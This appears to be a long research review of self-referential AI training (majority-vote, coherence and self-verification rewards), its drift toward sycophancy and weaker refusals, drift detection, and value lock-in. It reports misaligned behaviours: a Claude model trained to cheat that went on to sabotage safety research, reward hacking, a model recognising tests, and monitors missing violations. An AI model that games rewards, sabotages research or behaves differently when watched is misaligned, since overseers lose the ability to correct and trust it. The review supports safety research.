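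### Is the pretrained model an anchor?

Qiu and colleagues argue that coherence would not favour a consistent conspiracy theory as readily as the truth, because human writing shaped the pretrained model's prior, so policies that contradict well-established facts start out with low coherence. In their view, the prior anchors the loop even though no one labels anything during training. This is right as long as the prior stays frozen.

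But an anchor can also preserve a model's faults. Qiu and colleagues accept that the method can end in a coherent falsehood if the true policy does worse under the prior than an average one. They also note that a small flaw in the prior reduces accuracy only slightly but can do unlimited damage to alignment, because optimisation can exploit it. Africa and Mani's sycophancy result is a reason to worry about faults that are already coherent, though ICM wasn't among their seven methods. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, by Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), proposes making a model coherent while keeping it as close as possible to its original behaviour, which would also preserve any fault that was coherent from the start.

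One of Qiu and colleagues' experiments shows how coherence can spread a disposition. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job, and ran 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional answers, which hardly changed. By the end, an answer about photosynthesis included the phrase "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers say they chose the setup where the effect was clearest, and that two others gave less consistent results in the same direction. The experiment measured style rather than values, but a shared style makes each answer easier to predict from the others, and a consistent set of bad values could do the same.

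Later training can also change the prior. Qiu and colleagues used Qwen3 models of different sizes to score the coherence of answers from eight chatbots, then compared the scores with the chatbots' ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. As the scoring models got larger, the match improved most for purely pretrained models and least for models trained on human preferences. This result is only suggestive, because it covers just eight chatbots and uses popularity as a proxy for truth, but it implies that developers can't assume a finished assistant is as good a prior as the pretrained model it was built from.

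Anthropic's *Persona selection model* gives another reason to doubt that a pretrained model contains one stable set of values. In its account, a model learns many human-like personas during pretraining, and later training refines one of them, called the Assistant. When Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also began to misbehave much more broadly, such as by sabotaging safety research. If a model learns both honest and malicious characters from human data, each can be coherent, and a small amount of training may determine which one its answers fit.

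### Features that are easier to find than truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) test this problem most directly in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and a method simpler than ICM that feeds predictions back as examples. That simpler method had given labels about as accurate as ICM's. They did not run ICM itself or fine-tune any model.

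In one test, the model had to tell a correct maths solution from an incorrect one. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the two, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation on a random solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Agreement with a person was apparently more salient to the model than the other features, so the labels partly tracked the character's opinion. Training on such labels could unintentionally teach sycophancy.

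Another test used political statements that fact-checkers had rated. With a prompt about whether each statement was factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that were coherent but matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

The methods were also too confident where no correct answer existed. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with contested political claims and hoped the claims would get middling scores, but the methods were about as confident about the claims as about the maths. Training on such labels could turn a model's vague political leaning into a firm position.

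These failures are hard to notice on tasks that people can't judge, because a method that has found the wrong feature still produces consistent and confident labels. Researchers can't compare those labels with the truth, as they can on an ordinary benchmark. Combining several predictors, or adding easy examples with known answers, helped in some cases but not reliably.

### Coherent about whose values?

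*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM itself to moral judgments. On 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgments such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels agreed with people's at least 81% of the time in all four models. Fine-tuning on those labels worked about as well as fine-tuning on human ones. On ETHICS, a benchmark divided by moral theory, Llama-3.1-8B's agreement on commonsense morality rose from 65% to 86%. Its agreement on the utilitarian questions, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant, rose only from 52% to 60%.

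Both benchmarks measure agreement with crowd workers. Norm Bank is meant to record what participants thought, not to set a standard of what is right, and English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote the short scenarios in ETHICS. The results show that pretrained models hold a good deal of information about ordinary moral opinion and that ICM can bring it out, but they can't show that those opinions are correct or that another society would accept them.

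A test of social bias has a similar problem. Alizadeh and colleagues combined 38 human-rights statements with 213 groups of people and counted how often a model failed to affirm a right. ICM cut the failure rate from 12% in pretrained models to 4%. But some statements are worded as descriptions of the world as it is, such as one that people from North Korea have the right to leave any country. A model that labels this false may be correct, yet the test counts it as a failure. The expected answer is also the same for every group, so a search that favours uniform labels would do well whether or not it had reduced prejudice.

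Qiu and colleagues connect their theory to reflective equilibrium, a process that the philosopher John Rawls described in 1971. A person adjusts general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Qiu and colleagues give the example of slavery, which people came to recognise as wrong partly because it conflicted with principles of human rights. However, a slaveholder could also remove the conflict by denying that those rights applied to slaves, so coherence alone doesn't determine which belief to revise.

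Philosophers disagree about which opinions reflective equilibrium should start from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, any opinion can be a starting point on a permissive view, while only considered judgments can be on the mainstream view. A pretrained prior is closer to the permissive view, because it contains traces of every opinion in its training data. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, an older forum post, lists reflective equilibrium among the schemes whose own criteria determine when they have converged.

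Developers can choose the values by choosing the prior. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a model already trained for safety if the goal is alignment, which leaves the choice of values to whoever trained that model. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) makes the choice explicit by running ICM separately for different personas. The method assumes that a persona's position on one issue constrains its position on related ones, and searches for the labels that best fit together for that persona. Two personas with opposite politics can each get a coherent set of labels from the same model.

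## Which anchors keep the loop correctable?

Besides a frozen pretrained model, researchers have tried several other anchors for a training loop, and they constrain different behaviors. A proof checker can reject a wrong proof however confident the model is in it, but it doesn't check whether the model flatters the user. A penalty for departing from the starting model applies to every output, including flattery, but it preserves the starting model's flattery along with its honesty.

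The table lists the main candidates. "Values" here means standards for how a model should behave when there is no answer key.

| Anchor | What stays fixed | What it anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for departing from the starting model | The starting model's probabilities | Amount of change |
| Restart from the original weights | The point where each round begins | Amount of change |
| Few problems or early stopping | The amount of training | Amount of change |
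| Code execution or a proof checker | The checker's rules | Answers |
| True answers to some problems | Those answers | Answers |
| Copy of the model from the previous round | Nothing beyond one round | At most the speed of change |
| Separate supervising model | The supervisor and its written rules | Values, as the supervisor applies them |

### Limits on how far the model moves

A fixed reference model restrains training only if the penalty for diverging from it is large enough. He et al. added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.005 to majority-vote training, but the model collapsed only about 40 steps later than without it, and training became more erratic. The penalty also helped little with the certainty rewards, except that training on self-certainty did not collapse.

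A much larger weight, about 0.43, would stop an answer's odds from growing more than tenfold. An answer that started at 10%, right or wrong, could then never pass 53%. The same limit would hinder later correction. Suppose a model flatters users 90% of the time, and people train against the habit with a reward between 0 and 1 while keeping that reference and penalty. The rate can then fall no lower than 47%.

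Restarting each round from the original weights also limits change. In Roe and colleagues' preference training, it mostly kept traits from growing, but they did not try it with majority votes. Each restart brings back any fault the original model had.

Small training sets limit change because the votes soon become unanimous. Besides their runs on 32 and 128 problems, He and colleagues trained the same small Qwen3 model on the 40 problems of a single mathematics competition. The model did not collapse, and its accuracy rose on those problems and on a second competition. But a small training set doesn't protect a disposition. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a different training method and wore away refusals with only 20 requests.

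Early stopping works only if someone knows when to stop, and the time to collapse depends heavily on the settings. The model trained by He and colleagues collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts per vote and within 220 with 16, but with eight it lasted for the whole pass through the data. A stopping point that is safe in one setup may be too late in another. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a few problems with known answers, which would show when to stop to protect accuracy but would not reveal a change in refusals.

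### Checkers outside the model

A proof checker or test suite doesn't change its verdicts when the model changes, whereas a vote among the model's own answers can. He et al. argue that such checkers stay equally reliable as the model's outputs become more sophisticated, though they tested neither code execution nor proof checking. The argument is strongest for proofs. A proof checker applies fixed rules to every step, so the model's confidence and consistency don't affect the verdict, although a model can still prove the wrong statement if someone has translated the question badly. A test suite is weaker because it covers only the cases someone thought to include, and a program with hard-coded outputs can pass it.

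Even when the checker works, training can improve a model's answers and worsen its behaviour. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four Qwen2.5 models before and after Absolute Zero training, which bases the reward on running code. Average mathematics scores rose in all four, by 4.5 to 22.8 points. The average success rate of harmful requests also rose in three, by 1.9 to 8.5 points, and fell by 1.2 points in the fourth. The smaller changes may be noise, but the overall direction matches the loss of refusals that *Your Agent May Misevolve* found with the same method. Running a program tests whether it works, so that test gives a model no reward for refusing to write a harmful one.

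### A model that checks its own arithmetic

He and colleagues also had models check their own work on Countdown puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve. The solver combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, 3, 4 and 25 can make 103 as 25 × 4 + 3, which takes some searching to find but only quick arithmetic to check. The researchers trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 4,000 puzzles. After writing a solution, the model had to follow a checklist to verify whether it used each number exactly once and reached the target, then answer true or false.

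The paper is unclear about where the reward came from. The researchers write in one sentence that they used the true scoring function "for reward score computation", but the rest of their account indicates that the reward was the model's own verdict. Training on the true score was a separate condition, and the paper calls the self-verification reward a proxy. The researchers also tracked how often that reward was accurate, which would have been pointless if it had come from the true scoring function.

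Both models solved more new puzzles after this training than after training on the average log-probability of their responses. Around step 200 the rewards became less accurate, which He and colleagues interpret as the model exploiting its own checks. Reward accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. It learned with either of two checklists, while the base version learned with only one.

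He and colleagues count this as an external reward, but only the checklist is external. The model being trained applies it, so the method depends on that model being better at checking answers than at producing them. This is plausible for arithmetic, but a model that tends to flatter may also approve of flattering answers when grading. In Africa and Mani's study, the two methods in which a faulty model judged its own answers raised sycophancy the most on average.

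### A few true answers in the right places

Li Wang and colleagues, who had shown that wrong votes lead to more wrong votes, propose reinforcement learning with active verifiable rewards (RLAVR). During training, a program requests the true answers to a small share of the problems, 20% in the main experiments, and can use the majority vote for the rest.

An obvious choice would be the problems with the most divided votes, but labelling those barely helped. The researchers found a better guide in how far the vote would misdirect the update. Let $A$ be the list of weights that GRPO would give the rollouts if it used the true answer, and $\tilde A$ the list it gives them with the vote. The corrective advantage gap is the distance between the two:

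$$s=\|A-\tilde A\|_2$$

In the simplest case, where the rollouts affect the model's weights equally strongly and independently, the angle $\theta$ between the correct update and the vote's update satisfies

$$\cos\theta=1-\frac{s^2}{2G}$$

where $G$ is the number of rollouts. Suppose five of eight rollouts share a wrong answer. If the other three are right, $s$ is about 5.7 and the cosine is −1, so the vote moves the model in exactly the wrong direction. If only one is right and the other two are wrong in different ways, $s$ is about 4.9 and the cosine is −0.49. If the vote is right, the gap is zero and a true answer would change nothing.

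Calculating the gap requires the true answer, so the researchers trained two small classifiers to predict the gap from the model's internal activations, the spread of its answers and the length of its responses. Their method, CARE, trains on the vote for the 10% to 25% of problems where the vote looks most reliable. Among the remaining problems, it requests true answers for those with the largest predicted gaps and leaves the others out of training.

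The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The three middle columns show different ways of choosing the 20% of problems that receive true answers.

| Model size | Votes only | Chosen at random | Most divided votes | CARE | All true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 23.2% | 22.9% | 22.5% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| 4 billion | 32.0% | 32.2% | 31.5% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| 8 billion | 36.5% | 35.5% | 36.9% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

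CARE closed 55% to 88% of the gap between voting and full labelling. With true answers to 40% of the problems, the smallest model matched full labelling.

Much of the benefit seems to come from leaving problems out. For the 4-billion-parameter model, CARE discarded about 55% of the problems at each step. The simpler ways of choosing labels also worked better when training used only the labelled problems than when it added votes for the rest. So a few true answers can't be relied on to correct a loop that keeps training on bad votes.

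The labels came from the dataset's answer key, not new human judgments, and the tests covered only mathematics and logic. The idea could extend to dispositions: if five rollouts flatter a user and three give an honest correction, one human judgment would reverse the update. But people would have to agree on what counts as flattery, and the classifiers would have to predict where the model flatters, which the researchers did not test.

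### Comparing the model with its last version

Liao, Zhao and Cao (2026), in *Self-Evolve With a Reference*, use an earlier copy of the model as a source of comparison. In their system, AnchorLoop, one model writes practice problems, and another solves them with the help of a Python tool and trains on its own majority votes. A frozen copy of the solver from the previous round also answers each problem and takes its own vote. Each new rollout then gets a second score:

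$$r^{\mathrm{cur}}-r^{\mathrm{anc}}$$

where $r^{\mathrm{cur}}$ is 1 if the rollout matches the current majority and $r^{\mathrm{anc}}$ is 1 if it matches the old copy's majority. After the usual normalisation, this score supplies 60% of the rollout's weight and the ordinary vote supplies the other 40%.

Despite its name, AnchorLoop can use this score to push the model away from its earlier answers. Suppose four of eight rollouts give the current majority answer, two give the old one and two give other answers. The combined weights are about +0.9 for the current majority, −1.3 for the old one and −0.6 for the others, so training pushes hardest against the old answer. When the two majorities agree, the second score is the same for every rollout and has no effect.

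After three rounds, AnchorLoop's average mathematics score was 2.5 points higher than that of the same system without the old copy, for both base models tested. Its general reasoning score was 2.7 to 2.8 points higher. For Qwen3-4B, the system without the old copy gained 5.8 points in the first round but 0.9 in the third, while AnchorLoop gained 2.0 in the third. Replacing the copy every round also helped. The average mathematics score after three rounds was 55.2% with replacement and 53.0% with the copy fixed to the base model.

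Liao and colleagues measured reasoning, not safety or sycophancy. Their extra score could even speed up drift if it were applied to a disposition. If the previous version mostly corrected mistaken users and the current one mostly agrees with them, the extra score would penalize the rollouts that still correct users.

An earlier version of the model restrains drift only if the loop penalises departure from it. AnchorLoop includes such a penalty, tied to the original base model. A loop that keeps the same reference permanently tends to preserve the earlier model's dispositions, including any sycophancy. Replacing the reference every round only slows the drift.

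### A separate model as supervisor

Shi and colleagues' own method, ANCHOR, uses a second model as a supervisor. The model in training proposes tasks, plans, reasons and writes solutions, while the supervisor reviews this work and the results of running the code. The supervisor may point out errors, risks and wasted effort, but it may not supply the right answer. A program summarises the supervisor's comments on each batch and adds the summary to the training model's instructions for the next step.

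The supervisor's written rules make this an anchor for values. They cover malicious code, data leaks and attempts to win approval through excessive apologies or unrequested extras. Such attempts are close to flattery.

The researchers applied ANCHOR to Absolute Zero and to R-Zero, which He and colleagues list as a majority-vote method. The table shows the average success rate of harmful requests, so lower is safer. As a control, the researchers trained models with a fixed set of safety instructions and no supervisor.

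| Method and model | Before training | Self-training alone | With fixed instructions | With the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, 3B coder | 15.6% | 24.1% | 23.5% | 22.5% |
| Absolute Zero, 7B | 20.9% | 19.7% | 19.6% | 19.1% |
| Absolute Zero, 7B coder | 18.2% | 21.1% | 19.7% | 16.2% |
| Absolute Zero, 14B coder | 13.7% | 15.6% | 15.0% | 13.9% |
| R-Zero, 4B | 20.1% | 16.0% | 14.1% | 10.0% |
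| R-Zero, 8B | 19.2% | 12.8% | 11.2% | 7.9% |

The supervisor did better than the fixed instructions in all six cases, though sometimes by very little. It did not always undo the damage, and the 3B coder ended almost 7 points worse than it began.

R-Zero made the models safer on these requests but less resistant to reward hacking induced by an agent's memory. Resistance fell from 56% to 29% in the 4B model and from 61% to 34% in the 8B model. With the supervisor, it was 54% in the 4B model and 73% in the 8B model. Every reported rate is a multiple of 1/41, so the test apparently has only 41 items, too few to measure these seemingly large differences precisely.

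When Shi and colleagues removed feedback on the results of running the code, average performance across five measures of coding, mathematics and safety fell by 14.3%. Removing any other kind of feedback lowered it by 1.7% to 6.2%. So although the supervisor also improved safety, it relied heavily on an outside check of answers. Reviewing 30% to 40% of the steps brought nearly all of the benefit.

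A supervisor can share the faults of the model it supervises. The supervisor here was a Qwen3 model, and all the models in training were from the Qwen family. The tests did not include sycophancy, so they don't show whether the supervisor would have detected flattery it was itself inclined to produce.

People could judge such behaviour directly, but human preference data isn't automatically independent either. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) point out in *Alignment Tampering* that people compare answers written by the model, so the data can carry the model's biases. Answers from unrelated models or from people would give the judges a wider choice.

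### Detecting drift

Most anchors leave a model's values free to change, so developers also need to measure whether those values have changed. The collapse test from He and colleagues predicts gains in mathematics from how long a model can train on votes before collapsing, but it does not measure changes in values. With settings chosen to hasten collapse, seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps. The test used 1.19 billion tokens, less than a fifth of what ordinary training would have needed. An early collapse predicts smaller gains in mathematics, but a model that lasts longer may still have become more sycophantic or less likely to refuse.

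*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures dispositions directly. One set of 30 questions tests whether a model seeks more resources or influence than its task needs, and another tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six wordings. A third set contains 35 harmful requests. A separate model classifies the replies. Every model answers everything twice, and the difference between its two sets of answers shows how much apparent drift is noise.

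To produce drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The comparison model was fine-tuned on correct answers to the same questions, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

The smallest detectable drift is the smallest change that the test would find 80% of the time. For self-interest, it was about 3 percentage points in Qwen3.5-9B when the model reasoned before answering. It was 6.5 to 11 points when Qwen answered directly and in Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions.

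In a repeated loop, such a test can miss slow drift if developers compare each version only with the one before. A disposition that moves one point per round would never show up, but after ten rounds it would be ten points from where it began. Comparing every version with the original would make the test much more likely to find the change.

Reasoning can also hide drift. When three-quarters of the medical training answers were harmful, Qwen with reasoning on had a self-interest score only 1.2 points worse than the comparison model's, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points worse. Kaplan therefore recommends testing both ways. Averaging dispositions into one score can hide drift too. In a preliminary run, the average over seven dispositions did not change detectably, although self-interested behaviour had become about 18 points more common.

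### The same rate, but harder to remove

Neither test is designed to notice a disposition that becomes harder to remove while its rate stays the same.

Suppose two models each agree with mistaken users 40% of the time. The first agrees in 40% of its answers to every prompt, while the second always agrees on 40% of prompts and never on the rest. Kaplan's method would give both the same score, but the second would be much harder to correct with reinforcement learning. GRPO can favour one kind of answer only if a group of rollouts contains both. With groups of eight, 98% of the first model's groups would contain both but none of the second's would, so even a perfect external reward would produce no update for the second model. Fine-tuning on corrections written by people would avoid this problem, so how hard a disposition is to remove depends partly on the training method.

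Kaplan's procedure has each model answer every prompt twice, so it already collects data that could reveal this difference. The first model's two answers would disagree on 48% of prompts and the second's on none. Kaplan uses such disagreements to estimate noise. If disagreements became rarer while the overall rate stayed the same, that could mean the disposition had become more fixed.

Researchers could test this directly by reversing Kaplan's doses. They would take the self-trained model and a control model trained for equally long on true answers, then fine-tune copies of each on increasing numbers of corrective examples. With 30 questions per disposition and no reasoning phase, the two models' rates at a given dose would probably have to differ by 6.5 to 11 points for the test to detect the difference reliably.

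## What follows for value lock-in and human oversight?

A disposition that later training can't remove is a small-scale version of value lock-in. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares society to hot glass that people can still shape. The glass may later set in a beautiful or deformed shape and become much harder to change, according to a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022). He also expects values to face much less pressure to change if the world converges on a single value system, according to excerpts in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*.

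EA Forum's *Value lock-in* defines the term strictly, as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future of life from Earth can no longer be altered. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, define it by probability instead. Before global value lock-in, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. Finnveden and colleagues focus mainly on lock-in that lasts for millions of years. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make this feasible, but they say little about how likely it is.

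Two of their suggestions for keeping an institution's values stable resemble the training loops. The institution could consult a freshly reset copy of its original AI about hard decisions. It could also have many AI systems judge a question independently and take the majority vote, which would cancel out random drift. If 101 systems each follow the original values 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority vote matches those values about 98% of the time. But if all the systems have drifted in the same direction, the majority vote will reflect the drifted values.

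In that scheme, a vote settles one question without changing the stored values, whereas in majority-vote training it also changes the weights that produce the next vote. An institution that keeps its original AI can return to it, but when a training loop's reference model is updated every round, returning to an earlier version is possible only if someone saved the old weights.

### From self-agreement to lock-in

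The argument that self-referential training could lead to lock-in has four premises:

1. The training favours dispositions that the model already has.
2. It repeats many times without correction from outside.
3. Each model helps to judge or train the next one.
4. The people in charge rely on signals that the training itself shapes, so they don't notice the problem in time.

If all four hold, one developer's models could end up with values that are very hard to revise. That would still fall well short of the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, because other powerful actors might hold different values. Global lock-in would also require the same values to spread to other developers' models, or the models to gain control of institutions that nobody could challenge. The training experiments provide no evidence about either.

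Good evidence shows that training a model on its own confidence or agreement usually makes a clear majority answer to a single prompt more common. The claim that such training also strengthens existing dispositions is much less reliable. In experiments by Africa and Mani and by Khattar and colleagues, it strengthened some dispositions and weakened others, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which it will strengthen.

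### Why correction can become harder

Suppose developers discover that a self-trained model flatters its users, and they start rewarding rollouts that correct a mistaken user. If 1 in 10 rollouts does so, the chance that a batch of 16 contains at least one is

$$1-0.9^{16}\approx 81\%$$

At 1 in 10,000, the chance is only 0.16%, or about one batch in 625. In the other batches, every rollout gets the same reward, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce.

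Sharpening can bring about this change quickly. With a moving reference and $\beta=1$, seven full rounds of majority voting reduce a minority answer from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 10,000. Reversing this is harder in practice than in theory. In theory, seven rounds of an equally strong reward for the minority answer would restore it to 1 in 10, because each round changes the odds by the same factor. But this assumes that training takes account of every possible answer, however rare. Real training uses only the answers it samples, and the minority answer is now almost never sampled.

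Written examples avoid this problem. Take a simple model with one adjustable score for each answer, and let $p$ be the probability of the answer that developers want. If that answer earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average push on its score, before any normalisation, is

$$p(1-p)$$

This push is 0.09 when $p$ is 1 in 10 and about 0.0001 when $p$ is 1 in 10,000. If a person writes out the answer and the model trains to imitate it, the push is $1-p$, which is larger for rarer answers. It is 0.9 in the first case and almost 1 in the second.

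A model that rarely shows a behaviour on ordinary prompts may still be capable of it, so developers could also look for a prompt that brings it out. For example, a model that almost never corrects users may do so readily when its instructions ask for frank criticism. Developers could then train it to respond the same way to ordinary prompts, much as bias-augmented consistency training teaches a model to answer one kind of prompt as it already answers another.

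No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model trained on its own agreement or confidence is harder to correct than a similar model trained another way. The closest results are mixed. The study of the correct-answer extinction window suggests that lost answers don't return while voting continues. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, safety examples reversed most of the drop in safety, but the loop had an external reward. Gupta and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning partly reversed the effects of consistency training, suggesting that some of the changes are shallow.

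### Reasons the loop may not last

A bad training loop may ruin the model before it locks anything in, because developers are unlikely to build on a model that has collapsed or writes gibberish. But this gives little protection against a fault such as flattery, because a model that flatters can still be fluent and good at mathematics.

Developers can also restore old weights, which fully undoes the change in the model itself. They have to notice the problem, have a copy from before it began and accept losing whatever the model has learned since. Restoring the weights would not change text the model has already written or successors it has helped to train, so there is more to undo the longer a fault goes unnoticed.

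Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid the loop. In the comparison by Li Wang and colleagues, majority voting improved models less than true answers did, so a developer with a reliable answer key or test suite has good reason to use it. This is less reassuring for values, where there is no answer key and human judgment is expensive, so developers are most tempted to let the model judge itself.

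Confident models may be harder to oversee. In Ding's simulations, models whose favoured answers started above about 79% did not collapse. If a model flatters users in 95% of its answers to a certain kind of prompt, three full rounds of majority voting with a moving reference and $\beta=1$ would raise that to 99.7%. The increase is less than 5 percentage points, too small for Kaplan's test to detect reliably in a model that answers without reasoning first. But the chance that 16 rollouts include at least one honest correction would fall from 56% to 4%, making the flattery much harder to correct with rewards.

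The main worry is a confident disposition that people approve of at first and later see as a mistake. A test before training would easily catch a flattery rate of 95%, but nobody would have a reason to stop the loop if they approved of the disposition. By the time they changed their minds, the model might rarely show the alternative behaviour. This case remains theoretical, but it is close to MacAskill's concern that lock-in could happen before enough moral progress has taken place.

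### A loop that runs through people

Lock-in could also happen without rewarding a model for its own confidence or agreement. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a model learns people's beliefs, repeats them to its users, and later learns from users whose beliefs it has reinforced.

In their formal model, each person repeatedly measures an unknown quantity, with some error, and also consults an AI. The AI forms its belief from those of its users. Each user treats the AI's belief as independent evidence, even though it already includes the user's own earlier belief, so everyone counts some evidence twice. With $N-1$ users, the condition for lock-in is

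$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

where $\lambda_1$ is how much weight the AI gives each user's belief, and $\lambda_2$ is how much weight each user gives the AI's.

Suppose there are 100 users and both weights are 0.11. Multiplying the three numbers gives 1.21, and confidence in the shared belief eventually grows by the square root of that, a factor of 1.1, at each step. Over 100 steps, confidence would grow almost 14,000-fold, while the evidence from each person's own measurements grows only 100-fold. New measurements then barely matter, and the group keeps the belief that its early measurements suggested.

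The theorem shows that beliefs can stop responding to evidence, but not that they will be far from the truth. Any final estimate that differs from the true value counts as false, and the error could be small because the early rounds already combine the measurements of 100 people. The condition also depends on how trust changes with group size, and Qiu and colleagues note that people may give each opinion less weight in a larger group. They also note that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge work against lock-in.

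The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 GPT-4.1-Nano agents. Each agent held an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another instance of the model read all the opinions and broadcast a combined view. The agents took this view to come from an expert and then revised their opinions. In one run, the opinions started in two camps and ended tightly clustered after 200 rounds. This is not very surprising, because the researchers told the agents how much to trust the expert and sent them all the same combined view.

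Evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT models. After the release of new versions, the range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower, though in some cases it increased over time. The drops are consistent with the lock-in hypothesis, but people may also have used the new versions for different tasks.

If a model trains on its own votes, developers can replace the votes with human judgments. But those judgments are only partly independent if the model has already influenced the people who make them. Judgments from people who have not yet seen the model's answer would be a better check, though even they may have talked to an earlier version of the model.

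### How far developers have closed the loop

No developer appears to have published an account of training a leading model on its own votes or confidence. The closest published pipelines, including those in *Constitutional AI* and *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, have a model judge answers but keep some human standard, such as written principles or a grading scale. Anthropic's experiment with Internal Coherence Maximization went furthest in replacing human labels, but people still described what a good answer was, and the model labelled the data only once.

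Models also help build their successors in ways other than supplying rewards. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, proposes that the public track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well AI agents are overseen and how the company divides its computing power. These measurements don't include the share of training reward that comes from models, so they can show that AI is doing more of the research but not whether training is becoming more self-referential.

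Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Claude helped produce the 26% estimate by investigating how staff and AI systems carried out a sample of tasks, and a separate Claude model then rated the level of automation. If Claude models misjudge their own contribution, the estimate will contain the same error.

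HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed code change at Anthropic, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review has become a bottleneck. When Claude both writes and reviews code, author and reviewer may share blind spots. But developers can also run the code, which gives them an outside check that they don't have for judgments about values.

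The claim that each model helps build the next is therefore well established. There is less evidence that leading models supply the rewards used to train their successors' values, and the published examples all include human standards.

The claim that training repeats without outside correction does not fit what developers say about current practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

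Some of OpenAI's safety controls would do little about a gradual change in values. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, describes safeguards at three stages: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. According to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training takes place without internet access, and OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Containment limits what a model can reach, but a model can become more flattering without trying to reach anything, so the alignment tests and monitoring would have to detect that change.

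### What humans still review

AI systems do much of the monitoring. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that developers typically have one frontier AI agent check another's actions and written reasoning. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents inside AI companies, and developers often build them from their own internal models. Such a monitor may share the dispositions of the agent it checks.

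IT之家 reports that automated systems at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and pass the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, to people. Suppose 100 of the flagged transcripts each week showed a certain fault. If the priority ranking were no better than chance for that fault, people would see an example about once every 20 weeks. If the ranking worked perfectly, they could see 50 in the first week. Human review on this scale can reliably catch a subtle fault only if the automated system ranks it highly.

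Some evidence suggests that AI monitors miss violations. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post, summarises a letter that the directors of AISI sent to the British prime minister in November 2026. According to the letter, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of known violations when it monitored another model, and 51% when it could also read that model's written reasoning. One possible explanation is that the reasoning made the violations seem justified. The letter also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of test runs, even though the testers had tried to disguise them. A drift test is less informative if the model can recognise it, because the model may then behave differently than in ordinary use.

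Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. AISI found that, with no written working, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

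None of this shows that self-referential rewards are the cause. But the mathematical experiments show that such rewards can ruin signals that overseers could use. Disagreement between a model's answers is a warning of error, but training on votes removes that warning. Such training also gives the model no reason to keep its reasoning readable. A shared disposition could plausibly mislead an AI monitor in a similar way, but researchers have not tested this in a self-training loop.

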